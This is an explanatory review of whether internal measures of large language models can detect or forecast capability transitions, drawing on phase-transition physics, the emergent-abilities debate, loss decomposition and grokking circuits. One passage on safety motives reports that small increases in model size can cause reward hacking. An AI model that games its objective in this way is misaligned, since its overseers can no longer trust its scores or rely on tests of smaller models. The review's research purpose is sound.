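# Predicting capability transitions in large language models from measures of their internal structure

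## What an order parameter is and what it would have to do in a language model

An order parameter is a single quantity whose value indicates which of two qualitatively different states a system is in. Physicists use order parameters to study magnets, fluids and superconductors. Researchers who study large language models have borrowed the idea because these models sometimes gain an ability over a short stretch of training or a small increase in size, a change called a capability transition. They hope a number computed from a model's internals, rather than from its answers, could be used to detect such a transition or, better, to predict one while there is still time to act.

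### The magnet

Iron loses its magnetism when heated past a critical temperature, written Tc. The simplest model of this, the Ising model, treats the iron as a lattice of atomic magnets, or spins, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to line up, and heat disrupts this alignment. The magnetisation m is the average of all the spins. It is 0 when as many point up as down, and +1 or −1 when they all point the same way.

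An exact calculation of m would have to follow the effect of every spin on every other. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, sets out the shortcut that Pierre Weiss found. A single spin in a steady magnetic field h (in suitable units) has the average value tanh h, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. Weiss replaced the fluctuating neighbours of a spin by their average, so that each spin sits in a steady field proportional to m. The average that comes out must equal the average that went in. With no outside field, and with t standing for the temperature divided by Tc, this gives the mean-field equation:

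m = tanh(m/t)

The equation always has the solution m = 0. Whether it has others depends on the slope of tanh(m/t) at the origin, which is 1/t. Above the critical temperature, for example at t = 1.1, the slope is less than 1, so the curve stays below the line y = m for positive m, and zero is the only solution. Below the critical temperature, the curve starts out steeper than the line and then bends over to cross it. At t = 0.9, they cross at m ≈ 0.525 and, by symmetry, at m ≈ −0.525. Zero is still a solution, but it has a higher free energy than the other two, so the magnet settles into one of them.

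Magnetisation is the order parameter here, zero in one state and non-zero in the other. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity varied to make the system change state. Kadanoff notes that each phase transition has its own order parameter, such as density for a boiling liquid or the size of a connected cluster for percolation. Physics therefore has no universal order parameter that could be applied to language models, and a measure that shows when one ability appears may not show when another does.

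### Which state, and when

An order parameter describes a system's current state, but it is not enough to predict when that state will change. If someone cooled a magnet from t = 1.5 to t = 1.01 and recorded only the magnetization m, every reading would be zero, even just before the transition. Forecasting the transition requires a quantity that changes before the order parameter does.

The magnet happens to have one. *Mean-Field Theory of the Ising Model*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, derives the susceptibility, which is how much magnetisation a very small outside field produces. Above Tc, in suitable units, the susceptibility equals 1/(t − 1), so it grows without limit as the magnet cools towards Tc, while m is still exactly zero. The values below follow from the mean-field equation.

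| Temperature t = T/Tc | Magnetisation m | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.2 |

An experimenter can use this to forecast the transition without seeing the magnetised state. One divided by the susceptibility is t − 1, which plots as a straight line against t. Measurements at t = 1.5 and t = 1.3 determine the line, which reaches zero at the transition, t = 1.

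To make this forecast, the experimenter has to know the law that links the early quantity to the transition, and the mean-field law is only roughly right. According to the Edinburgh notes, the susceptibility of real three-dimensional magnets grows as (t − 1) to the power −1.25 rather than −1. If that power held over the whole range, the straight line through the same two temperatures would place the transition at about t = 1.08, which is too early. The extrapolation also gives only a temperature, so the experimenter must know how fast the magnet is cooling to predict when it will change. If the cooling stops at t = 1.01, no transition follows, even though the susceptibility has risen fiftyfold since t = 1.5.

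We have no established law of this sort for language models. Anyone who proposes an internal quantity as an early sign of a capability transition has to show from training runs that it changes before the transition, how far ahead it changes, and how often it changes without a transition following.

### "Phase transition" as an analogy

Strictly, a phase transition is a singularity, a point where some quantity jumps or has an infinite slope. Kadanoff explains why no finite system has one. The properties of a magnet in equilibrium follow from a sum of exponentials, one for each arrangement of its spins. A finite magnet has finitely many arrangements, and a finite sum of exponentials is a smooth, positive function whose logarithm is also smooth, so none of these properties can jump. Instead, the magnetisation changes more steeply as the number of spins grows, until a casual observer would call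 the change sudden. At a 1937 meeting in memory of the physicist Johannes van der Waals, participants could not agree whether the standard theory could produce a sharp transition at all, and the chairman put the question to a vote.

A neural network has finitely many weights and trains for finitely many steps, so the same caution applies to it. The analogy is also imperfect because the magnet in the equation is in equilibrium and a network partway through training is not. The magnet's magnetisation depends only on the present temperature, apart from the choice between up and down, while the network's state depends on the path that led there. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, cite a review in which Bahri and colleagues warn, for this reason, that "phase transition" in deep learning is a metaphor for a qualitative change of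 regime.

Much of the literature uses the term loosely, sometimes explicitly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, applies it to any qualitative shift in behaviour or representation. The survey does not assume that behaviour and representation shift together or that either shift is discontinuous. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), stays closer to the physics. It defines emergence as a statement about a sequence of models, indexed by size, training time or some other parameter, and one specified observable. The questions are then what value the observable approaches in the limit and how fast finite models approach it. The book also distinguishes the formation of a real mechanism from jumps that the choice of metric creates, which have long been disputed.

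Because a finite system changes over an interval rather than at a single point, the date assigned to a capability transition depends partly on the threshold the observer chooses.

### The vocabulary of a training run

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers to predict the next token. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, using the tokens themselves to compute how much to take from each. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

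A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. The recipe is everything the developer fixes before a run: architecture, data, batch size (the number of examples per step), context length (how many tokens the model can take in at once) and learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The seed is the random starting point, so runs that differ only in seed have the same recipe.

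A circuit is a group of network components that together carry out a behaviour. Researchers use ablation to check that they have found the right components. They remove or blank out a part and see what the model can no longer do. A progress measure is a number computed from a model's internals that changes gradually while a mechanism forms.

Zhao and colleagues found that, on many tasks, models of the same size either solve the task reliably or fail entirely, depending on the random seed. Larger models succeed more often. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on this finding using Pythia, a public family of language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with checkpoints from ten seeds per size. The paper finds that, within a training run, performance rises sharply when the model learns the attention patterns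 that the task needs.

This is a good reason to look for an order parameter inside the model. If size and training recipe determine only the odds of a run ending up in each group, a forecast based on them alone can at best get those odds right. A measurement taken inside a particular run might show which group that run will end up in.

### Three axes on which capabilities appear

Unlike the magnet, which has an obvious control parameter, a language model has at least three candidates. A measure that works when one of them varies may be useless when another does.

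Training time is the most convenient control parameter. The developer can save checkpoints of a single network as often as storage allows, and a researcher can compute the same internal quantity on each one. But unlike temperature, training time runs in only one direction, so researchers can't move a run back and forth across the transition to locate it.

Model size works differently, because each point on the axis is a separate network from a separate training run. No attention head in a 70-million-parameter model is the same head as one in a 410-million-parameter model. To plot an internal quantity against size, a researcher has to define it so that it means the same thing in networks of different shapes. The points are also widely spaced, since each new one requires a full training run, and results at every size vary with the random seed.

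Post-training is the training a model receives after its main training on text, chiefly fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits, and that it can also mask an ability in a way that simple changes to the model undo. An ability that appears suddenly in post-training may therefore have been present beforehand. An order parameter for post-training would have to distinguish an absent ability from one that is present but unused, a distinction that doesn't arise in the magnet.

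### Describing, detecting and forecasting

Published claims about capability transitions differ in how much they would help someone with a run in progress.

Describing a transition means looking back over a finished run and showing that some quantity changed when the ability appeared. Hong and Hong do this for a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on a small Shakespeare corpus. They tracked the length of the words in its output, the counts of correct and incorrect words, and statistics of how the words were distributed. Early in training, these measures shift together as real words replace fragments, a change that is not visible in the ordinary loss curves. They propose the coherence of words as the order parameter. It may well be one in the sense used for magnets, but it is a property of the output of a very small model, and it changes along with the ability,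 not before it.

Detecting a transition means recognising it while it is happening, using only the checkpoints saved so far. This is harder than finding one in a finished run, where later data show which change in a curve marked the transition. A detection rule has to be fixed without those data. An order parameter is in principle enough for detection, which only requires noticing that the state has changed.

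Forecasting a transition means predicting, before the ability appears, that it will appear and roughly when. An order parameter is not enough for this, for the same reason that magnetisation was not enough. A forecast's lead time is the number of training steps between the forecast and the transition, and a forecast is a false alarm if the ability never appears in that run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to forecast transitions for individual seeds, with calibrated intervals and a preregistered test.

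Authors do not always keep these grades apart, and progress measures are especially easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a quantity that can track a mechanism before the behaviour it supports changes, which sounds like forecasting. They add that researchers typically derive the measure from the completed mechanism at the end of training and then evaluate it on earlier checkpoints. A curve made this way can rise well before the ability does, but nobody could have computed it until the run was over. The measure can forecast the ability only if it carries over to a run whose outcome is still unknown.

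### Who proposed internal measures, and why

The term "progress measure" comes from a 2022 paper by Barak and colleagues, who derived one from theory. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed finding such measures by working out which circuit in a trained network produces a behaviour, then measuring how much of that circuit exists at each checkpoint. They wanted metrics that precede an abrupt change in behaviour, have a causal link to it, and vary more smoothly than it does. The loss already varies smoothly as models grow, but in their view it does not explain why the abrupt changes happen. Their test case was grokking, in which a small network suddenly begins to answer unseen problems correctly long after it has fitted its training examples.

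Safety was part of the motive from the start. Nanda and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues, who found that an increase of as little as 30% in parameter count can cause reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective by means its designers did not intend. A developer who tests the smaller model would see no sign of it. Barez and colleagues argue that tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the finished model if an ability can appear after a little more training or a small increase in size.

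Sharkey and colleagues list predicting new capabilities among the field's open problems. They suggest it might be feasible, citing some evidence that models acquire abilities in discrete units or in stages, and experiments on synthetic data in which new abilities coincide with abrupt changes in the path the weights take. But they note that most work on circuits explains a finished network, whereas prediction needs an account of how the circuits change throughout training. Most of this work also explains how a model produces one token, while many of the abilities that matter unfold over a long sequence of steps. They expect better forecasts to reduce disagreement among experts about which risks to prioritize, and to give companies time to prepare safeguards and governments time to write rules.

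The review calls accurate prediction in new regimes difficult, "arguably impossible", without an understanding of model internals, but it concedes that methods based on interpretability do not currently outperform those that treat the model as a black box. It asks researchers to compare the two every time. To pass that comparison for capability transitions, a measure taken from the internals has to give earlier or more reliable warning than the loss curve and ordinary test scores, which are much easier to obtain.

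## Deciding which transition to predict and how to detect it

A sudden rise in a test score can come from a change in the model or from the rule used to score its answers. An internal measure can give early warning only of a change in the model. Anyone who wants to predict a capability transition therefore first has to check that the rise reflects such a change, and researchers disagree about how many published examples meet this condition.

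### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted published test scores against training compute and found that, on some tasks, scores stayed near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose well above chance. In one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs), at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted such abilities.

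They also described a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters.

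Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that p rises smoothly with model size. Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives a mark only if every token is correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, a model gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer this gives:

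| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

A model with half of the total gain in per-token accuracy would reach an exact match score of only about 0.04. Most of the rise in exact match comes at the end, although nothing unusual happens to the model there. A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. With 200 questions, the weakest model in the table has an 82% chance of scoring exactly zero. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

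They tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced exact match with the number of token edits needed to correct each answer, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept exact match but generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In a collection of tasks called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. They also deliberately produced an "emergent" ability in image-reconstruction networks, whose error fell smoothly with size, by counting only the images with an error below a cutoff.

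Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option.

The multiple-choice grade is only a partial answer to that objection. The grade on a single question can flip from 0 to 1 when the probability of the correct option rises from 0.24 to 0.26. But a benchmark score averages many questions, and if they flip at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. A sharp jump in the average requires many questions to flip at about the same size, which the metric alone does not explain.

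### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested the metric explanation on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. They scored intermediate checkpoints by accuracy, by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, summed over the options and averaged over the questions. The Brier score is 0.75 for an even guess among four options and 0 for a perfect prediction. All three metrics stayed flat until the loss on the training text fell below a certain value, and then improved, so the loss might itself predict the transition.

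Schaeffer and colleagues also used the Brier score, and under it the jumps of Google's LaMDA models on BIG-Bench disappeared. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' result, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss rather than model size. Together, the results suggest that a continuous metric removes some jumps but not others, so each claimed transition needs its own check. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

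Later work has not settled the matter. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, cites further evidence of emergence under continuous metrics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reads the mirage argument as mainly about predictability, in that an ability called emergent because nobody could foresee it no longer qualifies once a metric makes it foreseeable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Barez and colleagues conclude that metric choice explains some cases but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs. They leave open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

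A jump that comes from exact-match scoring may still matter in practice, since a program with one wrong token may not run. But a developer can forecast this kind of jump without looking inside the model, by tracking per-token accuracy and calculating when whole answers will start to come out right. Internal measures are more useful when the continuous score itself stays flat and then moves.

### Why a smooth loss can hide abrupt changes

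The total loss, a continuous measure that developers already record, could look smooth even if a model learned every skill abruptly, and so could hide transitions. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Under its assumptions, predicting text depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the share of examples that depend on the k-th quantum follows a power law, proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

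Suppose each example depends on a single quantum, and the loss on that example drops from b to a when the model learns the quantum. Once the model has learned n quanta, the average loss is a plus (b − a) times the share of examples whose quantum it hasn't learned. For large n, that share shrinks roughly as 1/n^α, so the average loss falls toward a along a smooth power law, like those researchers measure in real models.

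For example, if α = 1, b = 1 and a = 0, the k-th quantum matters for a share 0.608/k² of the examples. If the time to learn a quantum is also inversely proportional to its share, and the first quantum takes 100 steps, the model learns the tenth at step 10,000 and the hundredth at step 1,000,000.

| Training step | Quanta learned | Total loss | Drop from the latest quantum, as a share of the loss before it |
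|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.392 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.058 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0060 | 1.0% |

At step 1,000,000, the loss on the examples that need the hundredth quantum falls from 1 to 0. The total loss falls from 0.00611 to 0.00605.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with this structure. It has 500 subtasks, and in each the network must classify the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string as odd or even. Some subtasks occur much more often than others, following a power law with α = 0.4. On each subtask, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks declined smoothly.

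The hypothesis fits real text less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in several Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). The loss dropped at one model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. If the hypothesis is right, predicting the latter tokens must draw on several quanta. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run per size.

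They also looked for quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions, meaning that similar changes to the weights would reduce the loss on each. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.24, while the theory implies −1.08. The measured exponent is uncertain by 0.2 or more, by their estimate, so this result is only weak support for the theory.

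The quantisation model can help researchers choose a target. A task that depends on one quantum, or on several that the language model learns close together, should show a jump, while a task whose quanta are spread out should improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues add that one might forecast a capability by estimating how often the skill helps to predict the training text, which would not require an internal measure.

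### Ways to detect a transition

**The slope of the total loss.** A large enough transition leaves a bump in the loss curve, which shows up as a peak in the curve's derivative. Barez and colleagues cite as an example the formation of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They caution that most transitions are too small to detect this way, so a curve without bumps is not evidence that no transition occurred. Ordinary variation between batches could easily hide the 1% drop in the numerical example above. A bump also doesn't show which ability changed.

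A researcher who knows which ability to look for can test for it at every checkpoint. In their study of induction heads, Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from a long context by taking the loss at the 500th token of a text and subtracting the loss at the 50th. Improvements that help equally at both positions cancel out, leaving only the benefit of the extra context. According to Barez and colleagues, this score changes abruptly while the total loss shows only a small bump.

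The score is continuous, so the exact-match argument does not apply to it. But someone has to choose the capability in advance, and many abilities have no obvious score. Such a metric also cannot detect when a model switches to a different method and performs just as well.

**Decomposing the loss on each example.** *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti et al., 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding transitions without choosing the capability first. Training moves the weights mostly within a small set of directions, and over a short stretch the change in an example's loss is approximately a sum of contributions, one per direction. Movement in one direction might lower the loss on an example by 0.3 while movement in another raises it by 0.25, so the ordinary loss curve falls by only 0.05. POLCA tracks each contribution separately and groups examples whose contributions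 follow similar paths.

In language models, many of the groups corresponded to grammatical constructions. One group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its loss contribution along one direction dropped suddenly. The loss contributions of appositive noun phrases (as in "my brother, a doctor") and similar-looking phrases, such as list items, moved in opposite directions, and the decreases were generally larger than the corresponding increases. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed no breakthroughs except very early in training.

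This is good evidence that a smooth curve can hide sudden changes, but those changes are not necessarily capability transitions. If the ordinary loss on a group stays smooth, the model's predictions for that group have not suddenly improved. POLCA may therefore be more useful for supplying internal measures than for defining the event those measures should predict. Someone also has to inspect each group to work out what skill, if any, it represents.

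**Distance between output distributions.** Another approach ignores right and wrong answers and asks how much the model's text has changed. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, borrowed it from physics, where researchers use it to find phase transitions without knowing the order parameter. One of their measures, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions p and q:

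D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here x ranges over the possible outputs. If one checkpoint answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and the next with probability 0.6, and both otherwise answer "no", the distance is 0.3. Arnold and colleagues search a training run by separately averaging the distributions over several checkpoints before and after a given point, then computing the distance between the two averages. A peak in this distance marks a possible transition.

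They applied a closely related distance to Pythia checkpoints, using 20 passages of web text and seven very short prompts. When they compared single neighbouring checkpoints, the short prompts gave clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. These peaks came from outlier checkpoints, where the output changed sharply and then returned almost to its previous state at the next checkpoint, so the model had not entered a new phase. Averaging over six checkpoints on each side reduced the effect of such outliers. The timing of some other peaks depended on the prompt.

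The method can find changes that nobody thought to test for, but a peak does not show whether the model got better or worse. In the yes-or-no example, the distance is 0.3 whichever answer is correct. A peak also may not reflect an ability. When Arnold and colleagues gave fully trained Pythia models a bare number as the prompt, the output changed abruptly between the prompts 2020 and 2021, probably because the tokenizer represents numbers below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 upwards as two.

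### What a usable target needs

Researchers can use these detectors to find candidate transitions, but a forecast needs a target that someone else could check. The target should also be a change in behaviour, because defining the transition by the same internal quantity used to predict it would make the forecast partly circular.

The score should be continuous, such as the probability of the correct answer, and the test set should be large enough to distinguish a weak model from one with no ability. If users care about exact match, a researcher can record both scores. If exact match jumps while the continuous score rises steadily, there may be no separate internal event to predict.

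Researchers have to set the criterion for a transition before they see the results. BIG-Bench includes a formula for sharpness, the emergence score. It is the range of a model family's results divided by the square root of the median squared difference between neighbouring results, with a sign for the direction of change. Five models that score 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.75 get an emergence score of 50, while five whose scores rise evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 get 4. Schaeffer and colleagues used the formula but treated a high value only as a hint of emergence. They also pointed out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. With tens of thousands of combinations, some will show a jump by chance.

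A fitted curve gives a more informative criterion. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* describes emergence as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, with one parameter for the threshold and another for the sharpness. In its standard form, the curve rises from 10% to 90% of its full height over an interval of about 4.4 divided by the sharpness. The paper reports that the sigmoid was the right form in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 capabilities. Some of those changes may still be gradual, because a sigmoid can also fit a slow rise, so a target would need a minimum sharpness as well as a threshold. It should also require the change to last for several checkpoints, to exclude outliers like those in Pythia.

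Finally, the target has to specify an axis, such as parameter count or training compute, because the same transition can fall in different places on different axes. Wei and colleagues list DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla as first exceeding chance on parts of MMLU at 280 billion and 70 billion parameters respectively. Gopher has four times as many parameters, but both models used about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute.

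A logarithmic axis for training steps can also make steady improvement look like a late surge. If a score rises at a constant rate from step 0 to step 100,000, 90% of the rise falls in the last third of a logarithmic plot that starts at step 100. Hong and Hong observe that earlier studies usually showed transitions on a logarithmic axis, and they looked for theirs on a linear one.

To predict when a model begins to benefit from long context, the target could be the first checkpoint at which the loss at token 500 is at least 0.3 below the loss at token 50, provided the gap lasts for the next two checkpoints. Time would be measured in training tokens. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and a real target would also specify a minimum sharpness and the text on which to measure the loss. Any alarm in a run that never meets the criterion would count as false.

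## Deriving a measure from a fully understood circuit

Once researchers have chosen a transition to predict, they need to find something inside the model that changes before it. Nanda and colleagues proposed deriving a progress measure from the circuit in a trained network. This approach has been developed furthest in small networks that learn arithmetic, where the transition is grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on unseen problems.

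### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect in networks trained on small datasets generated by simple rules. Accuracy on unseen examples could rise from chance to 100%, and this took more training when the training set was smaller.

Nanda and colleagues studied the effect in addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. They trained a one-layer transformer to give the sum when it received two numbers and an equals sign. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Each training step used the whole training set, so one step was also one epoch, meaning one pass through the set. They also applied weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

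Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. The test loss, a continuous measure, also dropped suddenly, so exact-match scoring does not explain the jump.

### How the network adds

By studying the trained weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. At frequency k, the number x has the angle w·x, where w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps:

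1. The embedding, which converts each input token into a list of numbers, supplies the sine and cosine of w·a and w·b.
2. The attention heads and a layer of 512 neurons multiply these to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

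The network sums the last quantity over several frequencies to get each answer's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct sum has the highest logit.

Take 50 + 80 at frequency 14. The number 50 corresponds to 14 × 50/113 ≈ 6.19 turns of the circle, which leaves an angle of 70.1° after the whole turns. Its cosine is 0.341 and its sine 0.940. The number 80 ends up at 328.1°, with cosine 0.849 and sine −0.528. Step 2 gives:

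cos(w(a + b)) = 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.79
sin(w(a + b)) = 0.940 × 0.849 + 0.341 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is also the angle of 17 at this frequency. The answer 17 therefore gets the maximum score of 1.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one, leaving little margin for error. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table simplifies by adding them with equal weight, whereas the trained network weights some more heavily.

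| Answer c | Score at frequency 14 | Total over the five key frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 21 | −1.000 | −2.34 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

Ablations support this account. When the researchers removed every frequency except the five key ones from the logits, the test loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the key sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 possible answers. A weighted sum of the five cosines also explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

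### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures. For each answer c, the logits form a 113 × 113 table with one entry per pair of inputs. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves in a and b. The logits L then split into three parts:

L = L_constant + L_key + L_rest

L_key contains the twenty terms that belong to the key frequencies, four products of sines and cosines for each. L_rest contains all the other waves. The measures are:

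- Restricted loss: the loss of the network when its logits are L_constant + L_key.
- Excluded loss: the loss on the training examples when its logits are L_constant + L_rest.

Restricted loss measures how well the network would do using only the circuit for addition. Excluded loss measures how well it would do on its training examples without that circuit. The researchers expected memorised answers to be spread over all the frequencies, so deleting five frequencies would hardly affect those answers. If the excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the network is starting to depend on the circuit for answers it previously memorised.

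### Three phases of training

The two measures divide the main run into three phases, although the training loss and the test loss show only two events.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

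Excluded loss began to rise around epoch 1,400, about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. Restricted loss started to fall during circuit formation, so it preceded the drop in test loss by at most 8,000 epochs. Test accuracy rose soon after cleanup began.

The network therefore had a working circuit before it could answer new questions. Its memorised answers still contributed to the logits, and on unfamiliar pairs they outweighed the circuit's contribution. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies from checkpoints saved during training, accuracy improved. Weight decay later had a similar effect by shrinking the weights that stored memorised answers, which made test accuracy jump.

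The researchers also used the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the weights are distributed over the frequencies, but it gave a later sign. It rose slowly at first and sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and faster during cleanup.

Four other seeds went through the same phases, and restricted loss again fell first. All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases began at different times, so knowing when memorisation ended would not have been enough to predict when the jump would come. In a typical run without weight decay, the network never generalised and excluded loss did not rise. This is a useful check against false alarms, but estimating their rate reliably would require many such runs.

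### Hidden progress on sparse parity

The idea that training can make steady progress while the loss curve is flat came from work on an even simpler task, sparse parity, which Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022).

The input is a string of n bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits determine the label.

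When three of 50 bits determine the label, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a partly correct guess predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one. If the label is the product of bits 1, 2 and 3, the product of bits 1 and 2 matches it exactly half the time, as does the product of any three wrong bits. In most of the architectures that Barak and colleagues tried, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped rapidly.

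The researchers showed mathematically that the average gradient already differs slightly between the relevant bits and the others. Training steadily amplifies this difference, but the error hardly changes until the amplification is nearly complete. For an idealised network, they proved that almost all the time before convergence passes with an error of at least 49%. Their experiments also gave evidence that training does not simply search at random until it finds the right bits. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one that it reaches, so some runs should succeed almost immediately, but the researchers saw no such early successes over a million trials.

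They also found that the time to convergence depended heavily on the network's initial weights and much less on the random order of the training examples. At least on these small problems, then, the initial weights contain information about when the transition will happen. This is encouraging for forecasting the transition from the network's internals, although a forecaster would still need a way to extract that information.

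### Competing circuits

The phases in modular addition raise the question of why a network that already fits its training data should build a second mechanism. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Training with weight decay minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

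where ‖θ‖ is the norm, or overall size, of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is correct, the prediction loss can still fall if the logits grow, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm, so training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit.

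According to this theory, grokking requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested whether these conditions are sufficient by simulating the two circuits as fixed lookup tables and letting training adjust the strength of each. When all the conditions held, the test loss fell after a delay. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell immediately.

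A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to store each new example, while a generalising circuit can handle new examples without storing them. Suppose, for illustration, that at a given level of confidence the generalising circuit needs 200 units of squared weight norm and the memorising circuit needs 0.2 units per example. They are equally efficient at 1,000 examples, the critical dataset size. With 3,000 examples, the memorising circuit needs 600 units, so training favours the generalising circuit. With 500 examples, the memorising circuit needs only 100 units, so training does not favour a switch.

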